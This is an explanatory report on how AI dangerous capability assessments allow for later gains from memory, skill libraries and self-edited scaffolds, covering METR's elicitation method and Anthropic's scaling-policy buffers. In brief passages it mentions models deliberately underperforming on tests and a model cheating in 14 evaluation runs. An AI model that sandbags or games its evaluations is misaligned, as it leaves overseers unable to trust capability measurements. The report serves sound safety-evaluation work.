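# How much dangerous capability assessments should allow for later gains from memory and self-improvement

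## What the elicitation gap is and how a frozen model can still gain

A dangerous capability assessment is a set of tests that an AI developer, or an outside group working with one, runs on a model to find out whether it could do serious harm or help someone else do it. Evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for the harm, such as breaking into practice computer systems, answering the laboratory questions that would hold up a novice trying to grow a pathogen, or doing AI research tasks unaided. They score the results, often as the share of tasks completed, and compare the score with a capability threshold, the level at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Many of the largest developers have published such thresholds. A typical one commits the company to tighter security and closer monitoring if a model can give a novice meaningful help toward a biological weapon.

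A model may score below the threshold because it can't do the tasks, or because the evaluators failed to elicit its full capability. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do in a test, and it takes real engineering. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, has written guidelines for it. Much of the work goes into the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, prompts, memory and a loop in which to act. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The scaffold runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the output and prompts it for the next step. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

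The same model can perform very differently depending on its scaffold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of memory error, on a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When Project Naptime put it into a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it had several. GPT-4 Turbo is long obsolete, but scaffolds still make a large difference. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which one fixed model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it ran in.

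The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test measured and the capability the same model could reach. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on capability but never an upper bound. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure might only mean that nobody has yet found the right setup. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim published without a description of how the model was run is really a claim about one testing configuration.

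### Missed on the day, or gained later

That definition covers two shortfalls. The first is capability that was reachable on the day of the test but that the evaluators missed, perhaps because the prompt was clumsy, a tool was broken, or the model had one attempt when ten would have been enough. The model may even have underperformed on purpose. The second is capability that becomes reachable only later, because it depends on something that did not exist on the day of the test, such as notes from work the agent had not yet done or a scaffold that nobody had written.

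Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make a similar distinction. Training counts as elicitation if it makes more reliable the behaviours a model can already practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search, and as creation if it enlarges that set of behaviours. They write about further training, which changes the model's weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets). But they list search, interaction, tool use and new information among the things that can enlarge the set, and an agent can gain all of these in ordinary use without any change to its weights.

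Suppose a model scores 30% in an assessment. The best setup available that day would have brought it to 42%, and after four months of accumulating notes it reaches 55%. The elicitation gap is 25 percentage points, of which the evaluators missed 12 and the agent gained 13 later. A safety margin is the distance an assessor keeps between a measured score and a threshold to allow for all sources of error and change. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one. The margin has to cover both parts of the gap, as well as sampling error and the mismatch between test tasks and real ones. The allowance is the part of the margin set aside for later gains from memory, skill libraries and self-edited scaffolds. In this example it should have been 13 points.

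The split between what a test misses and what the agent gains later depends on the effort put into the test. An evaluator who lets the agent practise for a week before scoring it measures some of the later gain, and so needs a smaller allowance for it. Better prompts on the day of the test reduce what the test misses but don't change the later gain.

### Three ways for a frozen model to gain

A frozen model is one whose weights do not change after the assessment. Most agents in use run on frozen models because, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), continually updating the weights is costly and complex. A post-training enhancement is any improvement made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning, prompting, tools or a better scaffold. The allowance excludes fine-tuning because it changes the weights, which in effect gives the developer a new model to assess.

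The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a pair made up of the model's parameters, θ, and the scaffold, Σ. An agent can improve through changes to either, though changes to Σ are usually quicker to make and easier to undo. When the model is frozen, only Σ can change, and it does so by one of three routes.

A memory store is text kept outside the model, written after some tasks and read during later ones. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company that makes such memory systems, built one for an agent that serves simulated bank customers. The agent can search the store during a conversation. Afterwards, it is told whether it was right and, if it failed, may also be given the correct sequence of actions. It then writes one rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it can retrieve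 in later conversations. The system ignores anything the agent tries to store during a conversation, so that confident mistakes don't go straight into memory.

A skill library is a stored collection of reusable procedures or code that an agent can use in later tasks. *Skill-R1* (2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedural artefact that guides how the model carries out a task but sits outside its parameters. It may be a set of instructions, a workflow or advice on using a tool. In the *Memento-Skills* cycle, the agent reads a relevant skill from the library, acts on it, and writes back a version improved in light of the result. Skills and notes are hard to separate in practice, because a precise enough rule is already a small procedure.

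The furthest-reaching route is the self-edited scaffold. A model rewrites the scaffold's code, prompts or workflow, and the changes are kept if scores improve. The same model may do both the rewriting and the tasks. The method requires tasks with checkable results, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement.

### Ten tasks, one agent

In a made-up example, an agent manages an office worker's phone, with email, a calendar and 400 contacts. It gets ten similar tasks, each asking it to find a group of people and send them something. The setting and scripts are modelled on what Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) observed in *No Reset* on GAIA2, a benchmark of simulated phone assistants.

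In task 1 the agent has only its instructions. It learns by trial and error that the contacts tool returns ten records at a time, pages through them, and invites the wrong one of two people named Anna Berg. The user corrects it, and the agent writes a note to check the employer when two contacts share a name. In task 2 it finds that note and picks the right person. It also writes and saves a short script that fetches and filters the contacts. By task 5 it has four notes and two scripts, and a single call replaces a dozen steps. After task 6 a model reads the logs, notices that the agent often gets dates wrong, and adds a step to the scaffold that compares every draft with the request. The new scaffold does better on the six old tasks, so it stays. The agent begins task 10 with seven notes, three scripts and the extra check.

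The model's weights are the same at task 10 as at task 1, so given the same text, it would produce the same answers with the same probabilities. It still performs better at task 10 because the text it receives and the code that runs around it have changed. If someone deleted the notes and scripts and restored the old scaffold, task 11 would go much like task 1. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model with only some of the skills for a dangerous task might pick up the rest from material in its prompt, and that it is hard to predict from a failed test whether it could.

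Experience can also hurt performance. In one of the sequences that Froger and colleagues ran, an agent's contacts script stopped at 130 records, and the agent reused it in later tasks with the limit still in place. In the office above, such a script would silently miss 270 people. Across 1,574 runs, those using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for those using scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the result.

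### Why ordinary tests miss these gains

Standard benchmarks reset the agent between tasks, so each task starts with an empty conversation and an empty disk. Resetting keeps task order from affecting the results, prevents one bad run from spoiling the next, and lets laboratories compare their scores. But in the office example, it means running task 1 ten times. Tablan and colleagues note that resets make learning between trials impossible, so they had to alter their benchmark to keep the memory store active across four trials of each task.

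Leaving out the memory reset doesn't by itself show how much memory helps, because scores can also rise when later tasks are easier. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets out a comparison that removes this effect, in which the evaluator runs the same task with and without the accumulated experience. The gain at task t is the difference in success rates, ΔP(t) = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t). If an agent with memory goes from 30% at task 1 to 55% at task 10, while the reset agent manages 40% at task 10, then memory has added 15 points and easier tasks account for the other 10. *PAST-Bench* (2026) grades whole sequences of related tasks, with separate episodes for a cold start, learning, evaluation and control, so that an evaluator can trace an improvement to a particular decision about what to keep.

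Froger and colleagues ran existing benchmarks without resetting the agents between tasks, with up to 20 phone tasks or 40 software repairs in a session. Every model produced 20% to 60% fewer output tokens (word fragments) and inspected 24% to 32% fewer files on the software tasks. Accuracy did not rise. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two points of their scores with resets on average, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. So an agent does not necessarily improve just because it keeps its history. But the tasks were not designed to teach the agents anything about the next one, so the result is weak evidence about how much an agent would gain if an operator kept it on one kind of work for months and corrected its mistakes.

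### Units for a gain

A gain in percentage points is the new score minus the old one, and a relative gain is the new score divided by the old one. The rise from 5% to 71% under Project Naptime is 66 points, or roughly fourteenfold, while the range from 20% to 80% across scaffolds is 60 points but only fourfold. The choice of unit matters most when someone uses the gain on one test to estimate the gain on another. Suppose memory lifts an agent from 10% to 20% on harmless office tasks, and the same model scores 40% on a hacking test. Adding ten points to the hacking score gives an estimate of 50%, while doubling it gives 80%, and only the second estimate is above a threshold of 60%.

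Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the chance of success in one attempt, and pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A second agent that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 20%. In Li and Liu's terms, the first agent has behaviours in the tail, which are rare in one attempt but visible in many. If memory later raises its pass@1 to 60%, an evaluator who had run ten attempts per task would already have found most of that capability. If memory lets the second agent solve tasks that it had failed in all ten attempts, the case for calling the gain new is stronger.

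The figure that matters for safety depends on the harm. Pass@k is relevant when an attacker can try many times and check each result, and pass@1 when the attacker gets only one chance. Some benchmarks also report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, pass^4 is only 41%.

Success rates can't exceed 100%, but a model's time horizon has no such ceiling. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes in half its attempts. An agent whose time horizon rises from four hours to six has gained 50%, whatever its score on any particular test.

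### What a wrong allowance costs

Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model scores 45%. An allowance of 10 points brings the estimate to 55%, so the developer releases the model without extra safeguards. Six months later, with a well-filled memory store, the model scores 62%. A dangerous system is then in use, and people may not notice because the weights are the same ones that passed. Barnett and Thiergart describe the same failure for warning signs in general, where the safety buffer turns out smaller than expected and the dangerous capability arrives before the next scheduled test. If the developer has published the weights by then, it cannot take them back.

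An allowance of 40 points would have caught that model, along with every other model that scores 20% or more. A developer whose last three models scored 22%, 35% and 45% would find all three over the threshold, and could have predicted this before running the test. The developer would then bear the burden of applying safeguards meant for dangerous models to harmless ones, and the assessment would no longer help anyone tell the two apart. The developer would also have a strong incentive to raise the threshold.

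Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test can put an upper bound on capability. If they are right, no finite allowance is certain to be large enough, and an assessor who insists on certainty would have to treat every model as dangerous. But an assessor can accept some uncertainty. The allowance then has to cover the gains agents are likely to make before someone tests the model again, and experiments can estimate those gains.

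## How an evaluator adjusts a measured score for later gains

METR published the first worked-out method in March 2024. It included an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful projects without human help, guidelines for elicitation, and an experiment on how much extra work on an agent raises its score. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. It now calculates its scores differently, and its recent assessments cover much more than a test score. But the 2024 documents lay out every step between a raw score and a decision, so a reader can see where the method leaves out gains from memory.

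### METR's procedure

The evaluator starts with two sets of tasks, a development set for improving the agent and a private test set for scoring it. Keeping them separate stops the evaluator from tuning the agent to the test tasks.

The evaluator carries out elicitation on the development set. The model needs at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools. Its scaffold has to let it reason step by step, run commands and handle tasks too long for its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The agent's computing budget for each task is at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it. The evaluator watches the agent fail, works out why, and improves it. Elicitation is good enough when another team could not quickly and predictably do better on the test tasks.

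The guidelines sort failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures don't reflect the model's capability and have a fix that works on nearly any task. A bug may cut off the task instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would change.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix for one kind of task that may do harm on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but if the evaluator tells it to hurry, it will make more mistakes elsewhere.

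The evaluator keeps working on the development set until no spurious failures remain and they have seriously tried to fix the most important failures of the other kinds. They then move to the test set. If a spurious failure turns up there, the evaluator can fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The evaluator may patch trade-offs in the same way as spurious failures, or work on them beforehand and accept whatever failures remain. The test score therefore already includes a little credit for improvements nobody has made yet.

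Next, the evaluator adjusts the score to what the model might reach after, say, several more months of elicitation, and compares the result with a threshold. The right adjustment depends on the decision. A developer about to publish a model's weights, for example, has to consider what outsiders might achieve by fine-tuning it. METR did not propose a full set of thresholds, because it had none it felt able to defend. It offered one very cautious figure, judging that an agent with a time horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if the developer scaled the model up by another factor of four.

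At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically and that they believe their safety margin is sufficient. METR suggested checking both statements later. Another team could try to beat the score, and the projection could be compared with what agents went on to do, which is the most direct test of an allowance.

### Where memory drops out

The guidelines treat a failure as spurious if the model lacks a few facts that would help on every task, such as today's date or how its tools work, because a standard paragraph in the prompt would fix it. They treat failures as real when the missing facts, hints or advice apply only to particular tasks, and the evaluator does not correct these at test time.

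A memory store can supply these task-specific facts, as it did for Tablan and colleagues' bank agent. A frozen model could therefore turn some of its "real" failures into successes just by working on similar tasks and taking notes. The guidelines don't discuss memory stores, but this seems a fairly safe inference from their wording.

One of METR's examples is a browsing tool that misreads certain websites, each of which needs its own extra code. An evaluator can't write that code for every website, but an agent that uses the same five sites every day can write it for those five and keep it in a skill library. Similarly, a fix that trades away performance on other kinds of work does no harm if the agent never does that work.

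It makes sense for METR to leave later gains out of the test score, as long as the later adjustment is large enough to cover them. If an evaluator supplied the missing hint for each test task, the score would partly measure the evaluator's knowledge. The guidelines also warn against testing models on tasks whose solutions they have memorised. And a note from one task helps with another only if the two have something in common, which an evaluator can't know in advance for every future user.

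### The scoring formula

METR's protocol sorts tasks into levels according to how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and tasks at each further level take four times as long as those at the level before. The evaluator works out the average success rate at each level, adds up the averages to get a total L, and converts it into a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

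An agent that completes every task at levels 0, 1 and 2 and none above has L = 3. Its horizon is 4³ = 64 minutes, which is where level 2 ends. Most agents have a more gradual profile, so failures on short tasks cancel out successes on long ones. The table shows one of METR's example profiles beside a hypothetical version in which memory has added ten percentage points at levels 2, 3 and 4.

| Level | Time a skilled person needs | Published profile | With memory (hypothetical) |
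|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4–16 minutes | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 16–64 minutes | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 | 0 |
| L | | 3.34 | 3.64 |
| H | | 1.7 hours | 2.6 hours |

Because the formula is exponential, an extra 0.3 in L multiplies the horizon by 4^0.3, or about 1.5, whatever the starting point. An agent's horizon would rise from 48 minutes, which is within METR's one-hour limit, to 73 minutes, which is above it.

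The formula also gives the same H whichever levels the 0.3 comes from. If memory had added 30 points at level 3 alone, H would still be 2.6 hours, but the agent's chance at level 4 would have stayed at 10% instead of rising to 20%. That difference matters a great deal to an assessor worried about a harmful project that takes a skilled person ten hours. So an allowance based on H alone can be too large or too small for a particular danger, even when the overall gain is right.

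### METR's experiment on later gains

To get a rough figure for the adjustment, METR assembled 195 fairly easy tasks from 12 families, including web research questions, estimation problems, programming puzzles and broken servers to repair. Only two tasks were hacking exercises, and only one was a machine learning experiment.

METR first ran three versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, from the model before any post-training to the version OpenAI released in June 2023. Then it kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools, added better tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and finally had the model propose eight actions at every step while a second model picked the best. The second model was a version of the first that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

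OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, a gain METR put at 26 points before rounding. Switching METR's best scaffold from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 produced about the same gain. METR's own improvements raised the rate from 30% to 38%. Each figure had a margin of error of six points, and the eight-point gain was not statistically significant.

Post-training changes a model's weights, so only the eight-point gain is relevant to a frozen model, and part of that gain relied on a fine-tuned helper. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make an agent dramatically more capable once someone has competently fine-tuned the model for this kind of work, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. The estimate could be too high or too low. METR had chosen some of the task families because an agent had already had some success on them, which might exaggerate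 differences between agents. But OpenAI had probably trained its models less for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones, which might leave more room for easy gains on the dangerous tasks.

The experiment is almost no guide to gains from memory, though. METR wanted to compare its agents with stronger ones but couldn't use methods such as Reflexion, in which a model writes down what went wrong in one attempt and reads the note before the next. Those methods need several submissions with feedback on each, and METR's tasks allowed only one, so the experiment didn't test whether agents could learn from earlier attempts. Its eight points are an estimate of what a small team could gain from better tools and prompts in 2023. An assessor who used them as the whole allowance would be assuming that memory adds nothing.

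### Gains measured in training compute

Eight points on METR's tasks are hard to compare with eight points on another test. Three months earlier, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve a model as much as an enhancement does. In principle, an evaluator finds it in four steps:

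1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ with which a model of the same family would reach that second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from published papers. They usually looked for a small model with an enhancement that beat a larger model without one. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

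Where no such pair of models existed, they sometimes estimated the gain from a trend. In one case, a better method of checking solutions added 8 points on a mathematics benchmark, while a model with 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

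Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. People often shorten this to "5 to 20 times", a phrase used in a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that collaborated on the study. The same page later gives a typical range of 5 to 30. Neither 20 nor 30 is an upper limit, because many of the estimates are lower bounds. In those cases, the comparison shows only that the enhanced model beat a larger one, not how much more compute the larger one would have needed to match it.

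Other problems push the estimates up. Researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their method does best. Some of the large models used for comparison were trained on too little data for their size, so an enhancement could match them too easily. The estimate for asking a model to reason step by step was more than 9 on many benchmarks in the original paper, but Davidson and colleagues got much lower estimates from better-trained models.

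Compute-equivalent gain works worst for gains from memory and self-improvement. More training compute can't replace a scaffold that browses the web or runs code, so for many agent tasks there is no equivalent amount of training compute to estimate. Davidson and colleagues describe Reflexion and Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that saves working code to a skill library, but give no compute-equivalent gain for either. Their one firm figure for an agent is for LATS, which searches through many possible solutions and reflects on the failures. LATS let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on short programming problems, a gain of more than 10, but used about 80 times as much compute per problem.

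They do give a figure for one form of memory, in which a model looks up similar passages in a large fixed database while it predicts text. This differs from a memory store of past tasks. The gain was 43 on one dataset and close to nothing on two others.

Their advice on assessments has held up better than the numbers. They advised evaluators to use the best enhancements available when testing a model, treat the result as a lower bound, and keep a safety buffer, for instance by lowering the success rate at which a task counts as passed. They did not say how large the buffer should be.

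### SaferAI's forecast

An allowance also depends on how fast gains build up after the test. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment. They asked how much one fixed model would improve as people invented new enhancements for it. This is the right question for a model whose weights are public or stolen.

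They took the estimates from Davidson and colleagues, added some of their own, and adjusted each to a guess for an "average task". On the database method, they noted that the gain of 43 came from a dataset whose text closely resembled text in the training data, and they cut it to 2. Then they had to combine the gains. Multiplying them all together would assume that each enhancement helps just as much when the others are already in place. Instead they sorted the enhancements into five categories, ranked the categories by size, and gave each one less weight than the one before:

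Total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

The paper's totals for late 2023 were about 169 for better fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among several solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a total gain of about 45,000. Multiplying them together would give about 860 million, so the result depends almost entirely on the exponent of 0.6, which the paper calls arbitrary.

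The resulting trend was a tenfold compute-equivalent gain per year. Other exponents they considered defensible gave gains from about fourfold to fortyfold. They rightly asked readers not to take the number too seriously. Much of the gain comes from fine-tuning, which doesn't apply to a frozen model. Newer enhancements also tend to use more compute when the model runs, so part of the trend reflects that extra compute. And a fixed model must run into limits that a trend line doesn't reflect. In their example, no enhancement is likely to make GPT-2, from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

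The scaffolding category is closer to what a frozen model could gain. Its total rose from 2 in July 2022 to 44 in October 2023, but most of that came from LATS, which is very expensive to run. The data also give some idea of what METR's experiment missed. On the short programming problems, GPT-3.5 scored 48% without a scaffold and 68% with Reflexion, and GPT-4 went from an average of 79% to 91%. Those gains of 20 and 12 points are larger than METR's eight, but they come from several attempts at the same problem, and a note that helps on a second attempt may be useless on the next problem.

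Lifland and colleagues recommended that future work focus mostly on raw performance instead of compute-equivalent gain. They also called for experiments that keep the base model fixed and add enhancements one by one and in combination. Later studies of memory, skill libraries and self-edited scaffolds mostly report raw scores, so an assessor no longer needs a conversion based on training compute to use them.

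### What METR does now

METR has replaced the sum over levels with a fitted curve. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's success from that time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

Its clearest projection beyond a test date is in the report that METR published in November 2025 on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then checked whether it had underestimated the model, much as its 2024 guidelines advised:

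- It read through failed runs and found seven faulty tasks. Without them, the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- It had marked 14 runs as failures because the model had cheated. Counting those as successes gave about 3 hours 50 minutes.
- It tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and a simple one with a feature called autocompaction. Both seemed to do worse than METR's scaffold.
- It asked OpenAI whether it knew of techniques or internal tools that would improve performance drastically. OpenAI stated that it had shared any it knew of, and METR took this on trust.

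These checks all concern capability that the evaluators might have missed during testing. To allow for later gains, METR estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing and projected that growth forward many times with different plausible values. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had had a similarly capable model 60 days before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the results for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most ways of doing the calculation would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and it judged that an agent at that level would still be unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own on the internet.

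So METR kept a margin of about a factor of 5 over the measured horizon, or 7.4 using the 20-hour bound, far more than the factor of 1.5 in the memory example. But the projection is about the next models OpenAI would train, not later gains by one frozen model, and it doesn't clearly include memory. The trend comes from agents that attempt each task in a separate run, so any gain a future model gets from months of notes would come on top of it. A factor of 1.5 would raise the projected 13 hours 25 minutes to about 20 hours, which is METR's upper bound. This is a pessimistic case because it requires both unusually fast progress and a substantial memory gain, but an upper bound is meant to cover such cases.

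By February 2026, a model from another company had already passed the worst case projected for April. METR measured a horizon of about 14 hours 30 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Wikipedia's article on METR. This isn't a fair test of the projection, which was for OpenAI's models, and METR had revised its tasks in the meantime.

Stating an allowance as a multiple of the time horizon raises further difficulties. In January 2026, METR (2026) put its usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, so a 1.5-fold gain is smaller than the uncertainty in a single measurement. Comparing the same model with and without memory on the same tasks should be more precise, because much of the error comes from the choice of tasks and affects both scores. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, so evaluators can't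 simply apply a margin set on software work to other skills.

Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by a given factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A memory system that doubled a weak agent's horizon might increase a strong agent's by a much smaller factor.

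Progress has meanwhile become faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 3.2 in six months, and a 1.5-fold gain from memory equals about two months of progress. A developer that trains a new model every few months needs a large margin anyway, so memory adds only modestly to it. A model with public weights has no such larger margin to absorb the gain, because the model itself never improves and nearly all of its later gains come from what people build around it.

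In its progress report for November 2025, METR (2025) also announced periodic risk assessments of whole companies instead of single models, drawing on real-world evidence, tests of the most capable models, extrapolation and information from the companies. These assessments can cover the agents that staff actually use, including any memory and tools those agents have built up, so evaluators don't have to predict the effect of such additions from tests of agents that start without them.

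The first results show that there may be little room left to add a margin for later gains. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July 2026 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. If a model may be over the threshold before anyone adds an allowance, the size of the allowance no longer decides the result, and the assessor needs other evidence that the risk is low. Outsiders can't check much of that evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative for its conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move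 faster.

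## The margins that companies and regulators apply

The European Union's code of practice requires AI developers to keep a safety margin for later gains but lets them choose its size. California and New York require no margin. Most of the largest companies promise to allow for some improvement after a test but do not say how much. Anthropic once set a figure but later dropped it and published its reasons.

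### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its first version, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models Anthropic tested and the next capability threshold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation. It is much like the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues proposed a few months later, but Anthropic used it mainly to compare newly trained models.

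A single enhancement could have used up nearly all of the sixfold buffer, because most of those that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Lifland, Becker and Campos estimated a rough trend of a tenfold gain per year. At that rate, a fixed model would have used up the buffer in about nine months. Neither estimate includes gains from keeping notes from past tasks.

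Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024. It had reviewed its first year under the policy and found that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of policy updates that it couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities rose fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later. The log describes a precise buffer as still an aspiration because the science of evaluations isn't mature enough to support one.

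That is a good reason to distrust the figure of six but a weaker reason to have no figure, because a company without a stated buffer still has to decide at each model release that the distance to the threshold is large enough. If it doesn't write that distance down, nobody can check later whether the decision was right.

### Four times the compute, or six months

The rules that replaced the buffer stayed in force until February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. It would run a full round of tests if effective compute had risen fourfold, judged by automated tests in the dangerous domains, or if six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated.

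The first trigger would have barely captured gains from memory, because Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, before a model has any scaffold. The second trigger was a better fit because it covered existing models as well as new ones, and a footnote listed improved prompting and agent scaffolding among the methods it included. But Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure how much these methods added, so the rule set a date for the next test without specifying how large the gain might be.

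In a full round of tests, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". An enhancement counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. Evaluators had to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain. They also had to make informal forecasts of how much such techniques would improve and how the model would do on the same tasks at the next round. Anthropic left a margin in case someone modified the model through its fine-tuning products, or stole it, in the months after the test. It conceded that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

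A memory store is plainly accessible, since it can be a folder of text files. But this wording is about advances in technique, and an agent that fills its memory store over four months is using a technique that already existed on the day of the test. A forecaster could correctly predict whether prompts and scaffolds would get better and still miss the whole gain from the notes added since the test.

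The 2025 policy had another kind of margin for its two thresholds on AI research. Anthropic could rule both out by showing that a model had not reached an easier checkpoint, the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The margin was the gap between that checkpoint and the work of a human researcher. This is a sensible design because the assessor only has to know that memory adds less than the gap, not exactly how much it adds, but it stops working once models pass the checkpoint.

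### What replaced the triggers

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and drops the firm lists of required controls.

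Anthropic's policy no longer includes the fourfold trigger or the six-month rule on accumulated enhancements. The version in force since 8 July 2026 requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the capabilities of the company's models, the threats they pose and the safeguards against them, and ends with an overall judgement of the risk. Anthropic states that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it prefers to make a reasoned case for safety each time. That case could include an allowance for memory, but the policy doesn't require one.

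The threshold for automated research has also changed, which makes an allowance for later gains less important. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. The second condition depends on what happens in the company as well as on test scores. Staff use agents with whatever memory and tools are available, so a measure of real progress would include any gain from them. Although the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects but hasn't yet observed, most of the evidence will arrive after the gain has taken effect.

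### A survey that looked three months ahead

The closest Anthropic has come to an allowance for a frozen model is a question in a staff survey. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, was the first report under the new policy and covered Claude Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic's models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, leaving no gap between score and threshold for a margin. The company instead asked 16 employees whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tooling.

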